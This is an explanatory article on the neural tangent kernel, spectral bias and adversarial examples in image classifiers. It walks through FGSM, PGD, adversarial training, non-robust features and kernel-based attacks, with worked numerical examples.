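# The neural tangent kernel, adversarial vulnerability and the features networks learn first

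## What are adversarial examples and the neural tangent kernel?

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores match the labels on a set of example pictures. Neural networks trained this way can be very accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but anyone with access to such a network can usually find an imperceptibly small change to a picture that makes the network give the wrong class the highest score. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

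The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which comes from the theory of neural network training, is a function of two inputs. It measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. In very wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so a formula can give the trained network's average prediction without training it. The formula also applies to slightly altered inputs, so researchers have used it to study where adversarial examples come from and whether the patterns a network learns early are harder to exploit than those it learns late.

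### Attacks, budgets and defences

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) but could not fully explain how inputs that look just like ordinary ones can confuse a network that generalises well. They guessed that such inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test picture.

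If a classifier labels an input x correctly, an adversarial example is a nearby input that it labels incorrectly. The largest distance from x that the attacker may use is the perturbation budget, ε. Most work on kernels and robustness measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). With a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker can change every pixel at once, brightening or darkening each by up to 8 levels.

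In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that such small changes matter because their effects add up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if the weight is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum rises by εmn. The change to each pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the sum grows with n, so thousands of invisible changes can greatly alter the score of a large picture. The paper argued that neural networks inherit this weakness because their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

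The same reasoning gives a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f(x), y))

Here f is the network, y the correct label and L the loss, which training tries to minimize. The gradient ∇_x L shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full amount allowed in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one backward pass through the network.

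The best-known example uses the image classifier GoogLeNet and a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the two images, which look identical, but the network classifies the original as "panda" and the altered one as "gibbon". On MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see a change of that size, but they still read the digits easily.

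FGSM is quick rather than thorough, as Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of size α and after each one moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed (the operation Π):

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇_x L(f(x_k), y)) )

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that a few isolated, far more damaging inputs could still exist.

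Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Both must be stated, because a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues report a network that scored 87.3% on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

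That network was already a hardened one, the product of adversarial training. The method replaces each training input by an attacked version, computed afresh against the current parameters, and trains on that. Mądry and his co-authors write it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the parameters: the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In their 2017 experiments, FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, whereas the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% against a far stronger attack, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy below the 95.2% that ordinary training reached. Training on worst-case perturbations seems to be essential. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random noise of the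 same size, the error rate on FGSM examples stayed near its old level, at 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

An adversarial example made with one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training pictures. This is called transfer, and it is far from guaranteed. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, compared with 50.0% against examples made on itself. But when examples do transfer, the accidents of a single training run cannot easily explain why. Independently trained networks must have something in common, and the obvious candidate is the data.

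### Useful features that a small change can flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues took up this candidate in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label. Such training doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label just as well, although people see the ears and miss the texture.

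Their definitions are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function φ from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A useful feature correlates with the label: the average of y·φ(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
- A robustly useful feature still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to each input: the average of min over δ of y·φ(x + δ) is at least some γ > 0.
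- A useful non-robust feature is useful on clean inputs, but an attacker within the budget can turn its average correlation with the label negative.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, whose experiments are central to the kernel account, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) treat each feature as a small classifier and measure its accuracy on clean and attacked inputs, instead of its correlation with the label. This extends more easily to many classes. They count a feature as robust if the attacker cannot push its accuracy to roughly zero, so "robust" in the kernel literature can mean something quite weak. For example, a feature that only outputs +1 or −1 and is right on 20% of attacked inputs has a correlation under attack of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which makes it non-robust under the 2019 definition but robust under the 2022 one.

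Ilyas and his co-authors supported the idea with two experiments. In the first, they chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong. For example, a picture of a dog, with no visible change, is labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test pictures with their correct labels.

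| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row, with fixed targets, is stronger evidence even though its numbers are lower. With random targets, the perturbation might leak a little visible information about the target class, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy. With fixed targets, every dog in the training set has the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible shape of dogs would misclassify the real dogs in the test set. The network still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must carry patterns that also appear in natural pictures and predict the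 class there.

The second experiment instead removes non-robust features from the data. Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network and took the activations in its last layer before the output to be the features it uses. For each training picture x, they picked an unrelated picture, altered it by gradient descent until its activations in that layer matched those of x, and gave it x's label. A new network trained on these "robustified" pictures, without adversarial training, had good accuracy on the original test set both with and without an attack. When they built the data from an ordinary network, accuracy on clean pictures was again good, but almost no robustness remained. The results also held when the two networks had different architectures, so it is unlikely that the pictures merely encoded the first network's weights.

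So useful non-robust features exist in standard image data and ordinary networks use them, but they need not be the only source of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalises, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. Researchers are still proposing rival explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

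The 2019 account also has a practical limitation. It infers the non-robust features from how networks behave after training on deliberately altered data, and does not show the features individually. If a network's prediction could be written as a sum of explicit functions, researchers could test each function separately for usefulness and robustness. The NTK provides such a sum, at least for very wide networks.

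### What the kernel measures

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with parameters w, and suppose for simplicity that the output is a single number. One step of gradient descent on a training input x′ moves the parameters along ∇_w f(x′), the gradient of the output at x′ with respect to the parameters. How far this changes the output at some other input x depends on how well the two gradients line up. Their inner product is the neural tangent kernel:

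Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

If the value is large and positive, a small step that raises the output on x′ also raises it on x. If the value is zero, a small step on x′ leaves the output on x unchanged. The kernel therefore measures how similarly the network, in its current state, treats two inputs.

For a linear model, f(x; w) = w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the kernel is the inner product x·x′. This doesn't depend on w, so training doesn't change it. In a neural network the gradients do depend on w, so in general the kernel is random at initialization, like the parameters, and changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that in the limit of infinite width the kernel is not random at initialization and stays fixed during training, provided that each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units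 feeding into it.

A rough count shows why. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ_j a_j σ(u_j · x),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and all the weights a_j and u_j start as random numbers of size about 1. Because of the factor in front, the output's sensitivity to any one weight is about 1/√m. The kernel multiplies two such sensitivities and adds up over the units, so it is in effect an average over m random units, and an average over very many units barely depends on the particular draw. That takes care of the randomness at the start. During training the output has to move by a fixed amount to fit the labels. If each of the roughly m weights moves by 1/√m, and each movement has an effect of 1/√m, the total is m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1, which is enough. With 10,000 units, then, a typical weight needs to move by only about 1% of its starting size. Each unit's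 contribution to the kernel changes just as little, and so does the average.

Jacot and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of any fixed depth with smooth nonlinear activation functions, over a fixed span of training time, as the layers go to infinite width one after another. They also checked it on finite networks with four layers. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown at a width of 500 but had stayed almost fixed at 10,000. Those networks used the ReLU function, which has a kink and so violates the smoothness assumption, but Jacot and colleagues suspected that the assumption only made the proof easier.

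When the kernel is constant, the network is linear in its parameters, though still non-linear in its inputs. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, in the infinite-width limit, the network follows its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters. They also found close agreement between real networks of practical size and their linearised versions.

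Theorists disagree about why the kernel stays constant during training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), show that an explicit scale factor can make almost any parametric model behave this way if its output starts near zero, which suggests that the cause is scaling more than width. Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), argue that scaling is not the reason and that not every infinitely wide network behaves this way. Both papers imply that a constant kernel depends on how the network is set up, so large size alone does not guarantee one.

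### The prediction in closed form

Once the kernel is constant, training on the squared difference between outputs and labels becomes an equation that one can solve on paper. Let X stand for the n training inputs, Y for the list of their labels, η for a small learning rate and t for training time. The prediction at any input x is

f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−η Θ(X, X) t)) Y

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

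- Y holds the labels, +1 or −1 in a problem with two classes.
- I − exp(−η Θ(X, X) t) is the progress of training. At t = 0 it is zero and the prediction is zero everywhere. As t grows it approaches the identity matrix I, and the network fits all the labels. Different parts of the labels get there at different speeds.
- Θ(X, X)⁻¹ converts the fitted part of the labels into a weight for each training input, and corrects for overlap: without it, two near-identical pictures would count double.
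- Θ(x, X) is a row of n similarities, one between x and each training input. It carries the result over to x.

With a single training input x₁, the matrices are single numbers, and the prediction at x is Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁) · (1 − exp(−η Θ(x₁, x₁) t)) · y₁. If Θ(x₁, x₁) = 2, Θ(x, x₁) = 1 and y₁ = +1, the output rises towards 1 at x₁ and towards 0.5 at x.

The formula requires Θ(X, X) to be invertible, and it gives the average over random initialisations. An individual network starts from its own random function, and some of that function remains after training at points away from the training inputs, so Tsilivis and Kempe often subtract the initial output before they compare a real network with the kernel. At the end of training the formula reduces to Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y. This is the minimum-norm interpolant, the smallest function, in the kernel's measure of size, that fits every label exactly.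 Because x enters only through the similarities Θ(x, X), an attacker who knows the kernel and the training data can work out the effect of changing x without seeing the trained network.

### The Gram matrix and its eigenvectors

The matrix Θ(X, X), the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, is the Gram matrix. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and aeroplanes that Tsilivis and Kempe used, it has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Like every symmetric matrix it splits into eigenvectors v_i with eigenvalues λ_i:

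Θ(X, X) = Σ_i λ_i v_i v_iᵀ

Each eigenvector assigns one number to every training input, so it describes a pattern across the training set. Multiplying the eigenvector by the Gram matrix only scales it by λ_i. Suppose there are two training pictures, each with similarity 2 to itself and 1 to the other. One eigenvector, with eigenvalue 3, gives both pictures the same value, and the other, with eigenvalue 1, gives them opposite values. If the pictures have opposite labels, the labels lie entirely along the second eigenvector. The network will fit them more slowly than it would fit equal labels, because the exponential contains η λ_i t and the second eigenvalue is smaller.

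Spectra from real data are far more lopsided. For 512 MNIST images and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, after dividing by the number of images. The first belongs to a pattern nearly constant across the images and is about 42 times as large as the second.

Tsilivis and Kempe use this split to break the final prediction into n pieces, one for each eigenvector:

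f^(i)(x) = λ_i⁻¹ Θ(x, X) v_i v_iᵀ Y

These are the NTK features. The factor v_iᵀ Y measures how much of pattern i the labels contain, and the rest of the expression extends that pattern from the training set to a new input. The features sum to the whole prediction. Each is an explicit function of the input, so one can attack it with FGSM, measure its accuracy before and after, and classify it as useful, robust or non-robust. The features depend on the labels and the training sample as well as the architecture, and an eigenvector is not guaranteed to correspond to anything a person would call a feature.

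### When the kernel stays put and when it does not

All of this applies exactly only in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, in which the parameters move so little that the NTK stays almost constant. The network still fits its training data, and we can analyse its training mathematically. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) restates the point that training a wide enough network is close to a convex problem, without the poor local minima that make ordinary neural networks so hard to analyse.

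In the feature-learning regime, the NTK changes substantially during training. Networks with realistic ratios of width to depth, trained with large learning rates, tend to be in this regime. The kernel computed at any given moment, called the empirical NTK, still governs the next small training step. But the closed-form prediction no longer holds, because the similarities it treats as fixed change during training. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel-based attacks target wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates, which are close to the kernel regime. Their study of adversarial training follows the empirical NTK of a deep convolutional network well outside that regime.

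## Why does a wide network learn some features before others?

Each NTK feature has its own learning speed, which follows from the closed-form prediction. On the training inputs themselves, Θ(x, X) becomes the Gram matrix, which cancels its own inverse and leaves

f_t(X) = (I − exp(−η Θ(X, X) t)) Y

The eigenvectors v_i split this into n separate equations. Write the labels as a sum of patterns, Y = Σ_i (v_iᵀ Y) v_i. The matrix exponential only multiplies each pattern by a number, so by time t the network has learned this much of pattern i:

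(1 − exp(−η λ_i t)) · v_iᵀ Y

The eigenvalue λ_i sets how fast the network learns a pattern. Fitting 95% of the pattern takes a time of about 3/(η λ_i), so a pattern with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long. The projection v_iᵀ Y sets how much of the pattern there is to learn and doesn't affect the speed.

In the earlier example with two training pictures, the pattern "same value on both" has eigenvalue 3 and the pattern "opposite values" has eigenvalue 1. If the target outputs are 1 and 0, the target is an equal mix of the two patterns, (½, ½) + (½, −½). When ηt = 1, the network has fitted 95% of the shared part but only 63% of the difference, so its outputs are 0.79 and 0.16. The second output has moved away from its target of 0 and returns only as the network fits the slower pattern.

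*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for finite ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a fixed output layer. After k steps of gradient descent, the error left along v_i is (1 − ηλ_i)^k times its starting size, which is close to exp(−ηλ_i k) when the steps are small. The proof needs a width that grows at least as the seventh power of the number of training inputs, far wider than any real network. Experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR still agreed with the prediction. The correct labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors, while random labels had projections of similar size on all the eigenvectors and took longer to fit. Labels built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue took the longest.

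Arora and colleagues' upper bound on test error uses the same quantities. Its main term is √(2S/n), where S is the sum of (v_iᵀ Y)²/λ_i over all the patterns. Labels that rely on patterns with small eigenvalues are slow to fit, and the bound also gives them a weaker guarantee on new inputs. As they replaced more of the correct labels with random ones, the main term rose nearly in step with the measured test error.

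### Slow and fast waves on a circle

Suppose the training inputs are evenly spaced points on a circle. The kernel of a fully connected network then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so each row of the Gram matrix is a shifted copy of the row above it. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. A wave of frequency k completes k full cycles around the circle.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to each unit's input. Up to a common factor, they are

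- 1/π² + 1/8 for k = 1
- (k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 up
- 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 up

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following learning times.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Learning time (frequency 1 = 1) | Share fitted when frequency 1 is 95% fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2263 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.0041 | 56 | 5% |
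| 10 | 0.0010 | 217 | 1.4% |

When the network has almost finished learning the lowest-frequency wave, it has barely started on frequency 10. At high frequencies the eigenvalues shrink like 1/k², so doubling the frequency makes learning about four times slower. Frequency 10 takes more than 200 times as long to learn as frequency 1. The 1/k² rule accounts for a factor of 100, and the rest comes from the extra 1/8 in the first eigenvalue.

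On a sphere, spherical harmonics replace sine waves, and their degree k corresponds to frequency. For the unit sphere in p-dimensional space, Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, found that the non-zero eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel shrink like k^(−p) when k is large. The circle is the case p = 2. On an ordinary sphere, with p = 3, doubling the frequency makes learning about eight times slower, and with p = 10 about a thousand times slower. Depth seems to have little effect on this rate. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that, with bias terms, the eigenvalues decay no faster than this at any depth, and its experiments suggest that deep networks have the same rate.

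### Does it happen in networks of ordinary size?

Networks tend to fit components with large eigenvalues first, and these are often the smooth or low-frequency ones. This tendency is called spectral bias. The name comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), in which Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues observed it in ordinary finite networks and did not use the NTK to explain it. They trained a ReLU network, six layers deep and 256 units wide, to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. The kernel formula implies the same order, since the size of a component does not affect how fast the network learns it.

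They also found that random changes to a trained network's parameters damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones. This result concerns robustness to changes in the parameters, not in the input.

Testing which frequencies a network learns first is harder with images, because nobody can compute a full Fourier transform over the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit. Rahaman and colleagues instead added a known wave, sin(k‖x‖), to the labels of a two-class MNIST task, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image's vector of pixel values. A low-frequency wave hurt the network's performance on clean labels, because the network learned the wave along with the digits. With a high-frequency wave, the error on clean labels fell at first, then rose as the network fit the wave. Making the high-frequency wave stronger hardly changed the lowest error reached during training.

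Training times also match the theory, at least on artificial data. Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. On the circle, where the theory predicts that the time grows like k² for a wave of frequency k, they measured exponents of 1.94 for a two-layer network of width 4,000, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and 2.11 for a residual network with ten hidden layers. On the sphere, where the prediction is k³, they measured 2.87 for a two-layer network and 3.13 for a deep one. These networks are much narrower than the proofs require, so the theory seems to work outside its formal conditions. But the targets were single waves on evenly distributed points, and they left open whether the theory is relevant to large practical systems. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits the kernel with explaining spectral bias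 only "for certain situations".

### Early training resembles a linear model

A spherical harmonic of degree 1 is a linear function of the input, so if networks learn low degrees first, a network early in training should behave like a linear classifier. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that it does for a broad class of inputs. For a number of steps proportional to (d log d)/η, where d is the number of input coordinates and η is the learning rate, the predictions of a two-layer network stay close to those of a simpler model trained at the same rate. This model is linear in the input if only the first layer trains, but it may need one extra feature that depends on the input's length if the output layer trains too. When the data vary by a comparable amount in every direction, the agreement lasts until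 the linear model is close to its optimum.

The proof uses the fact that two randomly chosen high-dimensional inputs are nearly perpendicular. Their kernel is a smooth function of x·x′/d, which is close to zero, so the constant and linear terms of its Taylor series capture nearly all of it. Those two terms are the kernel of a linear model. With n training inputs, the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the Gram matrix is of order n/d, and Hu and his co-authors show that the rest of the matrix is smaller by a power of d. This remainder contains everything nonlinear the network could learn, and the network learns it later because its eigenvalues are smaller.

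This theorem requires much weaker assumptions than the one by Arora and colleagues. If only the first layer trains, the width needs to be just slightly larger than d and can be far below the number of training inputs. The kernel has to stay nearly constant only during the early phase, so the network may leave the kernel regime later.

In a synthetic test with d = 50, 20,000 training inputs and a width of 256, the losses of the network and the linear model were indistinguishable for the first 1,000 steps. After that, the linear model stopped improving while the network continued to improve. Hu and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and horses, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. This was a harder test because the theorem assumes that the coordinates become independent after a linear change of variables, which is unlikely to hold for photographs. A fully connected network and a convolutional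 one, each with four hidden layers, both followed the linear model for about 1,000 steps before they started to reduce the part of the error that no linear function could remove.

Such a network therefore learns a weighted sum of pixels first. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output of this kind of function, so a feature can be simple and learned early but still not be robust.

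### Two meanings of frequency

"Low frequency" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. In the results above, it means that the classifier's output oscillates slowly as the input moves through the space of possible pictures. It can also refer to low spatial frequency, which means that brightness changes slowly from pixel to pixel within a single picture. Spatial frequencies are mostly low in a blurred photograph and high in a fine texture.

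A classifier can respond to high spatial frequencies in a picture and still be a low-frequency function of its input, or the reverse. For example, a classifier could divide the picture into a chessboard with squares one pixel wide, add up the pixels on the white squares and subtract those on the black squares. It responds to the highest spatial frequency a picture can contain, but it is a linear function of the pixels, so its frequency in function space is about as low as possible. Another classifier could compute sin(100b), where b is the average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. It ignores all spatial detail, but its output goes through about 16 cycles as the picture brightens from black to white.

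The two meanings are easy to confuse because they coincide in one common application. An implicit neural representation is a network that stores a single image by taking a pixel's position as input and returning its colour. Its input space is the image plane, so a slowly varying function is a blurry image. A classifier takes the whole image as input, so spectral bias in function space doesn't imply that the network will learn blurry patterns before fine ones.

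The training data determine which features a wide network learns first. In the linear model of Hu and colleagues, the kernel is essentially the inner product of two pictures, so its leading eigenvectors correspond to the pixel patterns along which the training pictures vary most. In photographs, these tend to be broad areas of light and dark. If the training pictures differed mainly in fine texture, the same network would learn the texture first.

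### What changes the order

The results for the circle and sphere assume evenly distributed inputs, but real datasets are highly clustered, as *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) points out. Each training input contributes to the network's updates, so a pattern in a crowded region has a larger eigenvalue than the same pattern in a sparse one, and the network fits it sooner. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) extended the theory to a circle divided into regions of different density, and the 2022 paper proved that two-layer networks are still biased towards low frequencies under more general uneven data.

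On other data, a network can learn higher frequencies before lower ones. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) presents spectral bias as a bias towards the principal modes of the dataset, meaning the directions in which it varies most. For very deep networks in a linearised regime, the paper constructs inputs whose correlations oscillate at some frequency μ, and the network learns frequencies near μ before lower ones. The network still learns functions with large eigenvalues first, as in the derivation, but whether those functions are smooth depends on the data.

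The learning order also depends on the architecture, including whether the network has bias terms. Without them, the two-layer ReLU kernel has an eigenvalue of zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so the network learns frequency 10 slowly but cannot learn frequency 3 at all. When Basri and colleagues fitted such a network to 51 points of a wave of frequency 3, it passed through the points using only even frequencies and varied wildly between them. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) showed that the eigenfunctions for convolutional networks are products of spherical harmonics, one for each pixel's colour channels, so a single frequency no longer describes them well.

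Some designers flatten the spectrum on purpose. Feeding the network sines and cosines of its inputs, or using sine waves as activation functions, concentrates the kernel on a chosen band of frequencies, according to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026). Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions, also have flatter NTK spectra and learn high frequencies more evenly. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that this can make training less stable.

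Finally, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that the update's strong and weak directions are about equal in size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of the data at each step, learns features one by one, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. It adds that Muon can therefore miss structure that generalises, so the usual order may be useful. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) claims only that such optimisers partly reduce the bias towards learning strong features first.

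*Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026), by contrast, lists Muon among the optimisers that still fit low frequencies much sooner than high ones. The two positions may be compatible, because this paper is about Fourier frequencies in implicit neural representations, whereas the Muon studies rank features by their strength in the data. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) suggests that no single ranking of optimisers is enough, since in its matrix-factorisation models an optimiser's bias also varies with the stage of training and with settings that people usually choose for numerical stability.

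*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) suggests that spectral bias should be strongest with smooth activation functions, small learning rates and plain SGD. Tsilivis and Kempe used small learning rates for the networks they attacked with the kernel, which should help those networks learn features in a clear order.

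## How does the kernel determine which small input changes work best for an attacker?

An eigenvector of the Gram matrix has one entry per training picture, but an attack needs one number per pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 task with cars and aeroplanes, each eigenvector has 10,000 entries and each picture has 3,072 pixel values. An eigenvector therefore can't be added to a picture, and on its own it doesn't give a direction in which to change one.

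The NTK feature f^(i)(x) = λ_i⁻¹ Θ(x, X) v_i v_iᵀ Y connects the two. Only the factor Θ(x, X) depends on the picture x, so the feature's gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇_x f^(i)(x) = (v_iᵀ Y / λ_i) · Σ_j v_ij ∇_x Θ(x, x_j)

where v_ij is the eigenvector's entry for training picture x_j. Each ∇_x Θ(x, x_j) is a pattern of pixel changes, the one that most quickly raises the kernel's value between x and x_j. The eigenvector supplies the weights for mixing these patterns. With the linear kernel x·x′, the pattern for x_j is just x_j itself, so the mixture is the same for every picture. With a neural network's kernel it generally changes with x, and one eigenvector can correspond to a different pixel pattern for each picture under attack.

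### The one-step attack

The kernel formula describes a regression, in which the output approaches +1 or −1, but FGSM needs a classification loss. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore pass the output through the function s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns it into a probability for class +1, and apply the usual cross-entropy loss. Let ŷ be 1 if the correct class is +1 and 0 if it is −1. The gradient of the loss is then

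∇_x L = (s(f_t(x)) − ŷ) · ∇_x f_t(x)

Since s always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the bracket is negative for class +1 and positive for class −1. FGSM uses only signs, so the size of the bracket drops out and the attack is

x̃ = x − yε · sign(∇_x f_t(x))

with ∇_x f_t(x) = ∇_x Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−η Θ(X, X) t)) Y

The attack moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the output if the correct class is +1, and in the direction that raises it if the correct class is −1. Tsilivis and Kempe call this the optimal one-step attack. Like any one-step attack, it is exactly optimal only if the output is linear in x over the whole range of allowed changes. They also derived attacks from a direct Taylor expansion of the output and noticed little difference in practice. Everything to the right of ∇_x Θ(x, X) is the same for all pictures, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it.

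At the end of training, the prediction is the sum of the NTK features, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. At an earlier time t, each term is multiplied by 1 − exp(−η λ_i t). Tsilivis and Kempe show that the gradient of the loss is also a weighted sum, made up of the loss gradients that each feature would have if it were the whole classifier. The weight on feature i is (s(f(x)) − ŷ) / (s(f^(i)(x)) − ŷ), which is always positive because the numerator and denominator have the same sign.

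The FGSM perturbation itself is not a sum of one perturbation per feature, because taking signs is not a linear operation. Its effect does split, however. To first order, the attack lowers y·f(x) by

ε · Σ_k |∂f/∂x_k| = ε · Σ_i sign(∇_x f) · ∇_x f^(i)

where k runs over the pixels and i over the features. One can therefore work out how much each feature contributes to the fall. A feature's contribution can be negative, if its gradient mostly points against the total.

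### What dividing by the eigenvalue does

Part of the effect of the factor 1/λ_i cancels, so features with tiny eigenvalues are less sensitive to input changes than the factor alone would suggest. On the training pictures, Θ(X, X) v_i equals λ_i v_i, so the feature takes the values (v_iᵀ Y) v_i, which don't depend on λ_i. A feature with a small eigenvalue is therefore no larger on the training data than any other feature with the same label projection.

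The eigenvalue does affect how large a function the network needs to produce those values. In the kernel's own measure of size, the norm that training minimises, feature i has size

|v_iᵀ Y| / √λ_i

With the linear kernel, this norm is the length of the feature's weight vector, which equals the feature's steepest slope. If two features have equal label projections and one has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, the one with the smaller eigenvalue is 10 times as steep. The squared norms add up to S = Σ (v_iᵀ Y)²/λ_i, which also appears in Arora and colleagues' bound on test error.

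A linear model with two inputs shows the consequences. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs are x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.05·z₂, so the second input's standard deviation is 20 times smaller than the first's. The target is 0.8·z₁ + 0.4·z₂, and the weights start at zero.

To reproduce the target, the model needs a weight of 0.8 on x₁ and a weight of 0.4/0.05 = 8 on x₂, which is larger because x₂ varies so little. The eigenvalues are proportional to the variances of the inputs, 1 and 0.0025, so the model learns the second direction 400 times more slowly. The table's last two rows assume that z₁ and z₂ are normally distributed, that the label is the sign of the target, and that each feature is used alone as a classifier.

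| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the input | 1 | 0.05 |
| Learning time (first direction = 1) | 1 | 400 |
| Share of the target's variance | 80% | 20% |
| Final weight | 0.8 | 8 |
| Change in output from a step of length 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 85% | 65% |
| Accuracy when an attacker can move the input by 0.1 | 81% | 4% |

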